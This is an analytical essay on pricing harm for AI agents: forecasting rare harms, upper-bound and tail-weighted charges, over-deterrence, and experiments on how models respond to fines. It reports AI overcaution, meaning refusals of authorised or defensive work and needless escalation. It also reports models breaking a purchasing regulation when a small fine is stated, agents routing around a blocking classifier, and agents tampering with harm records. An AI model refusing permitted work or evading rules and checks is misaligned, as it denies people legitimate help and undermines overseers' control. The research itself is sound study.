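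For charges on rare harms, how a benchmark scores forecasts matters more than how it ranks the systems that make them. Epoch AI describes the ForecastBench score as a version of the Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty. A system could therefore rank first without being able to tell a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-100,000 risk. A larger test wouldn't help much. Even if it had 3,000 questions about independent events, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance, there would be only a 26% chance that any of them happened.

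Harm forecasts are also conditional, because they compare acting with taking the safe default. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten post that draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year before the post. The researchers expected gradual improvement but still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

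The post also gives an example of why forecasts of unlikely events are hard to judge. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, within the year. The post lists this among several forecasts that underestimated AI progress. One surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Several surprises would be stronger evidence, but some experts treat them as a single error because advances in AI tend to come together. Similarly, harm forecasts for many copies of one agent could all be wrong together.

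Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can hide errors in the upper part of a forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested language models on a simulated strategy game. Some questions asked whether a quantity, such as a player's treasury, would exceed a threshold. Others asked for a range of values from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They scored the ranges with a measure that adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a rank correlation of +0.45 between capability and accuracy) but worse on the ranges at the longest horizon (−0.42).

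The failure occurred when a quantity's growth accelerated and could suddenly stop. More capable models detected the growth and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, so their forecasts were far too high when the growth ended. The same pattern appeared in simulated epidemics, but not in series that grew linearly before a crash. It also appeared in 1,339 records of American measles outbreaks from before the vaccine. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

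Identifying the risk of a sudden change didn't reliably improve forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the test, forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. It identified that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

This error would tend to make charges too high for harms that spread quickly until someone stops them, such as a faulty file that other systems keep copying. It doesn't show how models forecast disasters with a 1-in-10,000 chance, because one case in ten should exceed the 90th percentile. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole range of outcomes, or applying the Brier score at several high thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in autumn 2026.

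### Estimating rare failures from small tests

AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. A failure that never appears in the test may happen often after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before anyone has seen one.

Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each request, which is more informative than recording whether one answer was harmful. A request that has never produced a failure might still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so. The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. They fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability among larger numbers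 of requests.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. The forecasting method was fitted to only the riskiest requests. It underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. In estimating how often especially risky requests would occur, the first method was typically wrong by a factor of about six or seven, while the bell curve was wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000.

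A system that charges for harm could use the same idea by simulating a proposed action many times and estimating how likely each run was to end in disaster. But a forecast correct to within a factor of ten can still produce a charge anywhere between $10 and $1,000 when the right charge is $100. Jones and colleagues also tested increases of at most a thousandfold, and assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests. That assumption might fail under a charge, because the agent will move towards actions with low predicted charges.

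### Charging an upper bound

A designer who fears an underestimate can base the charge on the highest risk consistent with the evidence. In the simplest version, the evidence is only the record of past actions. After *n* actions without a disaster, the highest probability consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 such actions, the charge for a possible $1 million loss would be about $3,000. It would fall to $200, the highest gain in the running example, only after about 15,000 actions. The charge would deter an agent whose highest gain is $200 from ever starting to build that record, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as simulations or similar agents.

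A more elaborate bound uses what the forecaster knows about how harm occurs. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea with a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' forecasts can hide a minority's correct warning. The highest forecast can't be below the true risk, but it might come from a theory that the data make very implausible. So they use the highest forecast among the theories that remain plausible.

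Suppose a forecaster is considering these theories:

| Chance of a $1 million loss under the theory | Plausibility given the data | Charge if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | $1,000 |

Weighting each theory by its plausibility gives an average charge of $28, which is too low if the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by plausibility and keep each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is 10%, only the top theory stays and the charge is $10. If α is 5%, the 1-in-10,000 theory also stays, because 9% is more than 5% of 99%, and the charge is $100. If α is 1%, all the theories stay and the charge is $1,000.

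The bound provably holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the true theory's plausibility before any data arrived. If that plausibility was 10% and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.5%. In the example, an α that low produces the $1,000 charge, which stops every action, including the beneficial ones. The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list, so the guarantee doesn't cover a kind of disaster that none of the theories includes.

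Bengio and colleagues use the bound to block actions instead of pricing them. They tested it in a simulated game with ten options, where a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The system rejected almost every option when α was close to zero, and explosions were frequent when α was close to one. At values in between, the results were similar to those from averaging the theories. With a large α, the bound was usually below 50% for options whose true chance of explosion was 50%, even though it exceeded the true risk much more often across all options. So a bound can have a good overall record and still fail mainly on the most dangerous actions. The test involved common harms, and rare ones would be harder to check.

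Records of harm can also mislead the forecaster. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts *recorded* harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and averaging gives no reason to prefer the first. If α is small enough, the bound very probably keeps both theories, so the system could reject an action that would tamper with the records for the first time. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate.

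Chen charges the agent an upper bound on each action's risk. The agent starts with a fixed budget, and a gate deducts each charge from it. When a charge exceeds what is left, the gate blocks the action, substitutes a safe default or asks a person. If the bounds all hold at once with 95% probability, the total risk of the completed actions stays within the budget with at least 95% probability.

The budget limits the risk the agent takes on, but it doesn't limit the actual losses. If an agent with a $2,000 budget takes 20 actions, each charged $100 for a 0.01% chance of a $1 million loss, there is still about a 0.2% chance of at least one such loss. Chen also doesn't claim that the charges improve outcomes overall, since an agent may have no safer alternative or may move its risk elsewhere.

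The guarantee depends entirely on the bounds. Chen suggests conformal prediction, a method that sets the safety margin from a forecaster's past errors, but notes that the standard version can fail when the agent's choices depend on the charges. Rare disasters are also a problem because, nine times out of ten, a record of 1,000 past actions wouldn't include one, so it would give almost no information about the forecaster's largest errors.

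### Charging a tail-weighted average

A charge can also give severe losses more weight than their probability alone would justify. One option is to charge the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. In the running example, this 1% includes every disaster, so the average is $10,000. Chen warns that applying this kind of average step by step can produce inconsistent decisions over time, and uses a different formula as the standard case:

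charge = (1/γ) × ln(average of *e*^(γ*L*))

Here *L* is the loss, and the formula assumes that the safe default is harmless. The exponential makes large losses count for more, and γ sets how much more. When γ is close to zero, the charge approximately equals the expected harm.

| γ, per $1 million of loss | Charge at a 1-in-10,000 forecast | Charge at a 1-in-100,000 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $100 | $10 |
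| 1 | $172 | $17 |
| 5 | $2,927 | $295 |
| 10 | $116,000 | $19,900 |

The weighting doesn't correct a mistaken probability. At low values of γ, the forecaster that underestimates the risk tenfold still charges about a tenth of what it should. A γ of about 3.6 would raise its charge to the correct $100, but a designer would need to know the size of the mistake to choose that value. With an accurate forecaster, the same γ would produce a charge of nearly $1,000.

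For very large losses, even a tenfold error in the probability barely changes the charge. If the disaster would cost $1 billion and γ is 1 per $1 million, the charge is about $991 million at a 1-in-10,000 chance and $988 million at a 1-in-100,000 chance. Either charge is more than any ordinary action is worth. If losses can grow without limit, as in the example where each tenfold increase makes a loss 20 times rarer, the formula gives an infinite charge for any γ above zero. The designer then has to set a maximum loss to get a finite charge.

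## Beneficial actions deterred by overcharging

Upper bounds and tail weights protect against rare disasters by raising charges, but most of the actions charged more would never have caused a disaster. For some of these actions, the higher charge exceeds what the agent would gain, so the agent doesn't take them. The lost benefits are easy to overlook because they have no identifiable victim.

### Benefits to other people

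Suppose an action would gain the agent $60, bring other people $80 in benefits and do $100 of harm. The action is worth taking because its benefits total $140. But if the agent is charged $100 for the harm, it will decline, because it gains only $60. The right charge is $20, which is the harm minus the benefit to other people.

In the running example, suppose each of the 1,000 actions also brings other people $40. The right cut-off falls from $100 to $60, so an agent that pays $100 per action forgoes 200 actions it should take, even though the harm forecast is perfectly accurate. Their average net benefit is $20, so society loses $4,000, as much as it would from a $40 bias in the forecast.

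Many outside benefits don't cause this problem because somebody pays for them. If customers pay a delivery company the full value of faster delivery, the gain to the company's agent already includes that benefit. The problem arises when nobody pays for the benefit, such as when an agent repairs a security flaw in free software that thousands of companies use.

A designer could forecast outside benefits as well and subtract them from the charge. But then the agent can also lower its charge by finding actions whose benefits the forecaster overestimates. And if an action has an outside benefit of $130 and does $100 of harm, the right charge is minus $30, a subsidy. An owner could collect such subsidies by having the agent repeat actions that only look helpful.

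### Safety margins

A margin that grows with the forecaster's uncertainty raises the charge most for unfamiliar actions. Suppose a familiar action and an unfamiliar one each have a mean harm of $100, but the forecast has a standard deviation of $10 for the familiar action and $60 for the unfamiliar one. If errors are normally distributed, a charge equal to the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations will be too low only 5% of the time. This charge is $116.50 for the familiar action and $199 for the unfamiliar one.

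With the usual range of gains, the margin on the familiar action costs society about $680 per 1,000 opportunities. The margin on the unfamiliar action costs about $24,500, nearly all of the $25,000 benefit.

Margins can also lead an agent to choose a more harmful action. Suppose a familiar alternative does $150 of harm on average, with a spread of $10, so its charge is $166.50. An agent that would gain $190 either way picks this alternative over the unfamiliar action, and society nets $40 instead of $90.

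The margin is easier to defend when the agent can search for the version of an action with the lowest forecast. If ten versions are equally harmful and their forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of $60, the lowest forecast is about $92 too low on average. A $99 margin roughly cancels this bias, called the optimizer's curse, but it can be far too large for an agent with only one option.

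### Overcharges that stay hidden

A deterred action has no outcome, so nobody can compare its charge with the harm it would have done. Suppose a system charges for three kinds of action. Each kind has 1,000 opportunities, and each action would do $100 of harm. The initial forecasts are $40, $40 and $220, so their average is correct. The forecaster then replaces each forecast with the average harm it observes from that kind of action.

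| First charge | Actions taken | Later charge | Continuing loss per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 800 | $100 | $0 |
| $40 | 800 | $100 | $0 |
| $220 | 0 | $220 | $25,000 |

Learning from outcomes has corrected both undercharges but not the overcharge. The average charge has risen to $140, so a forecaster that began without bias now overcharges by $40 on average. Its records don't show this bias, because every charge that anyone can check is correct.

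Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose the $100 of expected harm is a 10% chance of losing $1,000, and the system bases its first charge on ten trial actions. If none of the ten causes a loss (a 35% chance), the charge is zero, the agent takes every opportunity, and later losses push the charge up. If two or more cause losses (a 26% chance), the charge is at least $200 and the agent stops acting, so the estimate never changes.

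Smaller overcharges become apparent, but slowly. At $180, the agent still takes 100 of every 1,000 opportunities, and the outcomes of those actions show that the charge is too high. This is an advantage of charging over a ban, which produces no outcomes. Undercharges for very rare disasters can also take tens of thousands of actions to detect.

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the problem's formal statement to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, and notes an older parallel in medicine. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who look ill, estimates of how well the doctors diagnose the disease can be biased. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in hiring, credit and content moderation.

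The actions an agent takes may also be unrepresentative of those it declines. In the earlier example, a flat $100 charge stops all 500 actions that do $50 of harm and gain up to $100, but none of the 500 that do $150 of harm. The records then show an average harm of $150, and a forecaster that relies on them raises the charge to $150. Every later record is consistent with that charge, because the data never include the 250 less harmful actions that are worth taking, which would add $6,250 of net benefit.

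Lenders have tried to fill such gaps with "reject inference", which estimates how declined applicants would have repaid (*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, 2021). For a harm forecaster, such an estimate is another forecast and may repeat the original error. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, and they propose using cases on which experts decide consistently. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts guess what would have happened to patients whose recovery nobody could observe. Reviewers could make similar guesses about a sample of deterred actions.

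*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if the decision-maker approves. An untested patient still has the disease, and symptoms may appear later, but an order that an agent never placed has no outcome to discover. The owner notices the lost gain and may complain, but that doesn't reveal what harm the order would have done.

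### Actions that would teach something

Even a correct charge can deter an action that is worth taking for the information it would provide. Suppose a new kind of action either always does $20 of harm or always does $180, with equal probability, and nobody knows which until someone tries it. The action gains $90 each time, which is less than the expected harm of $100, but there will be 100 opportunities to take it.

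Suppose an AI agent can take an action up to 100 times, gaining $90 each time. The harm per action is equally likely to be $20 or $180, and the first try reveals which. Expected harm is $100, so trying the action once costs society $10 on average. If the harm turns out to be $20, the other 99 actions are worth $70 each, or $6,930 in total. If it is $180, the agent stops. The trial is therefore worth about $3,455 on average, but an agent that considers only the current step declines because the $100 charge exceeds its $90 gain.

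A patient agent might make the trial anyway if it expected the charge to fall to $20 after a good result. But when many owners' agents use the same gate, one agent's trial also corrects the charge for the others, another benefit the agent isn't credited for. This is one reason to exempt some actions deliberately.

### How much evidence to require

A system might charge an agent only when there is enough evidence that its action is harmful. Requiring less evidence catches more harmful actions but also penalises more harmless ones. Kaplow analyses this trade-off for courts in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. He uses "chilling" only for the discouragement of benign acts, meaning acts that do no harm to others.

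In his model, some people have an opportunity to do a harmful act and others to do a benign one. Each acts if the gain exceeds the expected sanction. Lowering the evidence threshold slightly raises the expected sanction for both groups. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, breaks the two effects down as follows:

deterrence benefit = rise in expected sanction on harmful acts × number of harmful acts per dollar of gain at the margin × (harm − gain)

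chilling cost = rise in expected sanction on benign acts × number of benign acts per dollar of gain at the margin × gain

At the best threshold, the gain from deterring additional harmful acts equals the loss from deterring additional benign ones. In Kaplow's example, a change in the threshold raises the expected sanction from $100 to $110 for an act that does $300 of harm, and from $10 to $12 for a benign act. Each newly deterred harmful act would have brought the actor about $105, so preventing it saves society about $195. Each newly deterred benign act costs society about $11.

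If there are five harmful and five benign acts per dollar of gain, the change deters 50 harmful acts and 10 benign ones, for a benefit of $9,750 and a cost of $110. But if benign acts are 100 times as common as harmful ones, the cost is $11,000 and the threshold should stay where it is. If the expected sanction on benign acts were $60 before the change, each benign act deterred would cost about $61, and the cost would exceed the benefit once benign acts were about 16 times as common as harmful ones.

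A low threshold for charging makes sense when the harm is large, when a small increase in the expected charge would deter many harmful acts, and when false charges are still rare enough to discourage only acts of little value. A high threshold makes sense when benign opportunities are common, when a small increase in the expected charge would deter many benign acts, or when lowering the threshold would sharply increase false charges. For an agent that takes thousands of routine actions a day, the number of benign ones is probably the strongest reason to require good evidence before charging it.

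This differs from the case of false charges on the safe default, where both kinds of error weaken the incentive to refrain. Kaplow finds that the best threshold in that case maximises the difference between the chance of charging someone who acts and the chance of charging someone who refrains, whatever the size of the harm. When benign acts are a separate choice, the best threshold depends on the size of the harm. A rule that charges whenever an act is more likely harmful than benign ignores that size, so it gives the best threshold only by chance.

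The number of false charges is a poor measure of how many benign acts a system deters. A system that deterred every benign act would have no false charges. Kaplow shows that a stricter standard of evidence can increase the number of false charges, because it encourages more people to do benign acts.

A threatened sanction deters the benign actions with the smallest gains, but a gate that permits or forbids actions can mistakenly stop any of them. For such gates, Kaplow therefore calculates the cost from the average gain instead of the gain at the margin. The table applies this to 1,000 benign actions with gains spread evenly from $0 to $200. In each case, errors stop 125 of them.

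| Type of error | Average gain of the actions stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A later $125 charge on a random 20%, which the agent can't predict | $12.50 | $1,560 |
| A posted $125 charge on a random 20% | $62.50 | $7,810 |
| A block on a random 12.5% | $100 | $12,500 |

Kaplow also notes that larger sanctions allow a tougher standard of proof. Suppose a system charges $125 for 80% of harmful actions and 20% of benign ones. If requiring stronger evidence reduces these shares to 50% and 2%, a $200 charge keeps the expected charge on harmful actions at $100 but cuts it from $25 to $4 on benign ones. The loss from chilling falls from about $1,560 to $40. This works only if the agent can't tell beforehand when it will pay. If the system posted the charges in advance, the agent would know which half of the harmful actions carried no charge.

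*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives a rough idea of the trade-off for AI agents. In its experiment, people decided whether to approve agents' requests. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests and 110 of 120 legitimate ones. Those who saw the fullest account of the consequences approved 29 and 103, so they rejected 37 more unsafe requests but also seven more legitimate ones. This trade is worthwhile if the net harm of an average unsafe request is at least a fifth of the value of an average legitimate one. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other nearly as much.

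### How cautious AI agents already are

Several papers from 2026 measure how often AI systems turn down work they should do. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 sets of matched tasks for agents that use software tools. Each set includes a task that sounds alarming but is authorised and one that sounds routine but is forbidden. AI judges examined every step and its result.

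| System | Alarming but authorised tasks completed | Routine-sounding forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can fail to complete a task because it lacks skill or because it refuses. But the uncensored Qwen model completed 90% of the authorised tasks, which suggests that the standard version failed on most of them through caution. The tasks were deliberately difficult to judge, so these rates don't measure how often agents refuse ordinary work.

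Some of this caution did not make the agent safer on the forbidden tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. This raised GPT-5.5's completion rate on the authorised tasks to 57.8%, and the agent still handled 99.5% of the routine-sounding forbidden tasks safely. However, its safety score across all types of task fell by 3.9 points. A separate guard program that checked the agent's use of tools cut completion of the authorised tasks to 18.2%.

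Refusals can also deny people protection. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused or evaded 12.2% of the requests, and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. Words such as "exploit" raised this rate from 11.2% to 30.5%. The rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% for the rest, and removing the mention lowered the 21.8% to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ.

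An agent can also be too cautious by passing decisions to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or escalate. They told the models how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when it was 91%. To minimise expected cost, a model should escalate when the chance of an error exceeds the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. GPT-5-nano therefore behaved as if an error cost about 11 times as much as an escalation, and GPT-5-mini as if it cost about twice as much.

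False-block rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, Anthropic found a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real internal requests. Besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) in a separate test of deliberately varied risks.

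A false block doesn't always forfeit the full benefit of an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude looks for another route when an automatic check blocks an action, so the block may only add a little extra time. If people must approve everything instead, they stop paying attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

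Agents also act when they should hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, changing one detail in each pair so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those that didn't. The reason to hold back was often a missing detail or conflicting evidence, not alarming language. Together with the results on refusals, this suggests that agents are often cautious about the wrong things.

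### Caution from training and caution from a charge

None of these tests charged the agents for harm. The caution came from the models' training, the software around them or a gate, and a charge would add to it. If training makes an agent behave as if every action carried an extra $30 cost, a correct $100 charge moves its cut-off to $130. In the running example, society loses $2,250 even though the forecast is perfect.

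A designer could measure this by first offering the agent the same opportunities with no charge. The agent in the example would still decline the 150 with gains below $30. Without this test, the designer might think the charge deterred actions that the agent would have declined anyway, or blame the forecaster for excessive caution that began in training.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment partly separates the two, because they later told models that an error cost four times as much as an escalation. GPT-5-mini then made the cost-minimising choice 75.8% of the time, up from 64.7%. Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but reached 78.8% when it also reasoned at length. However, the models were only told about the cost and weren't charged it.

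The refusal studies suggest that trained caution doesn't always work like an extra $30 charge, which the designer could offset by lowering the actual charge to $70. An agent that refuses because a request contains the word "exploit" may refuse at any charge, while ignoring a real danger described in plain language. Lowering the charge would then encourage the harmful actions without encouraging the beneficial ones.

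### When chilling is worth its cost

Deterring some beneficial actions is worth accepting when the harm is irreversible and the benefit can wait. Suppose an agent would gain $120 by deleting some files, but there is a 10% chance that no other copy exists, in which case deleting them would cost someone else $1,000. The expected harm is $100, so deleting the files now is worth $20. Checking for a backup first costs $5 and prevents the loss. The agent then deletes the files only in the 90% of cases where a backup exists, so checking first is worth $103 on average.

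A patient agent would check for a backup first, because finding one would reduce the charge to zero. An agent that looks only one step ahead would pay $100 and delete the files at once. To make it wait, the charge has to exceed $120. That is more than the expected harm, but it leaves society $83 better off. If someone could restore the files for $50, the extra charge would be a mistake, because deleting them would be worthwhile even without a backup and the check would waste $5.

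Agents' own caution doesn't seem to fill this gap. In Liu and colleagues' tests, when models should have held back, they refused at almost the same rate whether the task would change something (63.0%) or only produce information (62.0%). Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A higher charge for cancelling before the new booking is secure would address that mistake directly.

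The argument fails when delay would lose the benefit. During an attack on a computer network, an agent that delays closing a vulnerability because the charge is high may let the attacker in, and the resulting harm can be irreversible too.

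## How AI agents have responded to charges in experiments

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent treats a charge as a loss. The legal scholar Noam Kolt disputes this for AI agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), arguing that they don't value money by default. Unlike an employee, a language model doesn't need money for rent, so a fine can affect its choices only through its training, its instructions or the software around it.

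A developer can train the agent on its gain minus the charge, which makes the charge part of the agent's objective. An operator can describe a fine in the instructions and leave the agent to weigh it. Or the software can deduct every charge from a budget and block any action that the remaining budget doesn't cover, which limits the agent whether or not it tries to avoid charges.

A budget limits harm but doesn't make an agent choose the best actions. Suppose an agent that ignores charges has a harm budget of $50,000 for the 1,000 opportunities in the running example, each of which does $100 of harm. It takes the first 500 it meets, which gain $100 on average, so the net benefit is zero. An agent that weighs a $100 charge also does $50,000 of harm, but it takes the 500 opportunities with the largest gains and produces a net benefit of $25,000. An agent with a budget could do equally well if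 it knew roughly which opportunities were coming and saved its budget for the best ones.

### A purchasing agent and a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested what happens when the instructions describe a fine. Each of twelve language models played a company's purchasing chatbot, with instructions to get good value because budgets were tight. An employee asked the chatbot to choose a vendor for toner cartridges, and a state environmental regulation covered the purchase. The two vendors with the relevant environmental certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the three without it charged between $2,800 and $3,100.

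The cheapest uncertified vendor therefore saved the company $2,400. The full gain from breaking the rule was somewhat larger, because the uncertified vendors also offered better quality and delivered in two or three days instead of seven or eight.

The instructions described one of three fines, or none.

| Fine | Chance of paying it, as worded | Assumed probability | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
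| None | Not mentioned | – | – |
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 20% | $480 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 50% | $2,400 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 80% | $5,760 |

The models received only the words, and Okamoto and colleagues assigned probabilities to them for their own analysis. The choice of probability matters most for the medium fine. If a model interpreted "possible" as 30%, the expected fine would be $1,440 and the model should break the rule. The predictions for the small and large fines depend less on the assumed probabilities. The small fine doesn't exceed the saving even if the company is certain to pay it, and the expected cost of the large fine exceeds the saving at any probability above one third.

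The wording of the rule also varied. The firm version required certified vendors, the informational version stated only that a regulation existed, and the optional version stated that certified vendors weren't mandatory. An agent that followed the deterrence condition and counted only the penalties it was told about would ignore these differences. It would break the rule when the fine was small or absent and obey it when the fine was large.

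Across all twelve combinations of wording and fine, compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another.

| Model | Firm rule, no fine | Firm rule, small fine | Change with small fine (points) | Informational rule, no fine | Optional rule, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | −66 | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | −52 | 32% | 48% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | −21 | 19% | 27% |
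| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | −12 | 71% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 84% | −12 | 72% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | −7 | 93% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | −4 | 96% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 0 | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 77% | 79% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 0 | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

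When a firm rule required a certified vendor and no fine or other penalty was stated, ten models always complied, although breaking the rule would have saved $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when a small fine was added, but was 100% again with a large fine. Gemma 4's compliance fell to 48% with the small fine. Five models complied 100% of the time with either fine.

Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, and some come from as few as 15 because Okamoto and colleagues exclude runs in which the model named no vendor. They put the 95% confidence interval for a single result at roughly 20 points, but near 50% compliance it is closer to 20 points in each direction. The declines for Gemini and Gemma are much too large to be chance. The other five declines range from 4 to 21 points, and DeepSeek's 12-point decline could be a difference of just three purchases. They write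 in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, which is too strong a claim for the firm rule.

With the informational wording, the small fine lowered compliance in half the models, including some that had reacted little or not at all under the firm rule. Kimi's compliance fell from 93% to 40%, DeepSeek's from 71% to 20%, and Grok's from 60% to 8%.

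### Why a small fine can be worse than none

Under the deterrence condition, a small charge deters at least as much as no charge. Okamoto and colleagues explain the opposite result with Gneezy and Rustichini's 2000 study of day-care centres. When the centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. On this account, people treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule, and a low price makes breaking it look worthwhile.

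Another explanation is that a model assumes penalties are serious when its instructions don't mention them. A small fine would then lower the penalty it expects. Gemini's results of 100%, 34% and 100% would fit the deterrence condition after all, because instructions with no stated penalty would have the same effect as a large fine.

In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 simulated people, each with an age, income, education and other traits, who had an opportunity to commit theft, assault or a prostitution offence. They described the likely punishment at six levels, from none to extremely severe. With the model Qwen2.5-72B and profiles based on a developed country, crime rates fell as the punishment grew, and reached zero once serious consequences were likely. But when the description said that people rarely got into trouble, the rates were much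 higher than when it didn't mention punishment. So the models seem to have acted as if some punishment was likely even when none was described.

These models were predicting what a character would do, in some cases fairly well. When punishment wasn't mentioned, Qwen's simulated theft rate for that country was 1.16%, compared with a recorded rate of 1.35%. A purchasing agent has its own task, so it might respond differently.

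Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling Gemini that breaking the firm rule carries no penalty. If its compliance fell to 34% or lower, its earlier obedience probably depended on an assumed penalty. If compliance stayed near 100%, the fine itself must have weakened the rule.

Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving penalty figures out of the instructions for models such as Gemini and Gemma, but a system that posts charges gives the agent such figures. If an assumed penalty explains the results, the agent is responding to the charge as intended, and the designer only has to get the amount right. If instead putting any price on a prohibited action weakens the prohibition, the designer should not price actions that the agent must never take.

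### Compliance is not the same as correct deterrence

Okamoto and colleagues count every purchase from an uncertified vendor as a failure, which makes sense for a legal duty. But a charge for predicted harm is supposed to allow worthwhile actions. Suppose buying from the uncertified vendor does $480 of harm and the system charges $480. The purchase saves $2,400, so society gains $1,920 if the agent goes ahead. By this measure, Gemini responds correctly to the small fine about two thirds of the time. Qwen never goes ahead under the firm rule with that fine, so it is over-deterred every time.

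Suppose the harm is $3,000 but is mistakenly forecast at $480. Each uncertified purchase costs society $600. If Gemini made the purchase in 66% of cases, the average loss would be about $400 per opportunity. With the firm rule and no charge, the loss would be zero. An underestimate could therefore do more damage than the bias formula implies, because it could also remove a restraint the model already had.

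Qwen would make the correct choice in this second case, but only because it ignores the charge, so a designer can't correct its behaviour by improving the forecast. Running the same model with several charges, including one far below the gain and one far above it, would show whether it responds to charges at all.

### When wording outweighs the price

When the instructions said that the rule wasn't mandatory, Gemini complied only 18% of the time under the same $7,200 fine, even though the expected fine was still more than twice the saving. GLM complied 27% of the time and Gemma 48%. Gemini's low compliance suggests that it doesn't simply compare prices, although its recovery under the large fine makes it look as if it does.

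A cost-cutting policy from the company's board had an even stronger effect. When the instructions included that policy and the wording was informational, compliance fell to between 0% and 4% in Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma, whatever the fine. An agent that minimised total cost would have paid $2,400 more to avoid an expected fine of $5,760. These models probably took "cost" to mean only the purchase price. An operator who wants an agent to weigh a charge may have to state that the charge counts as a cost.

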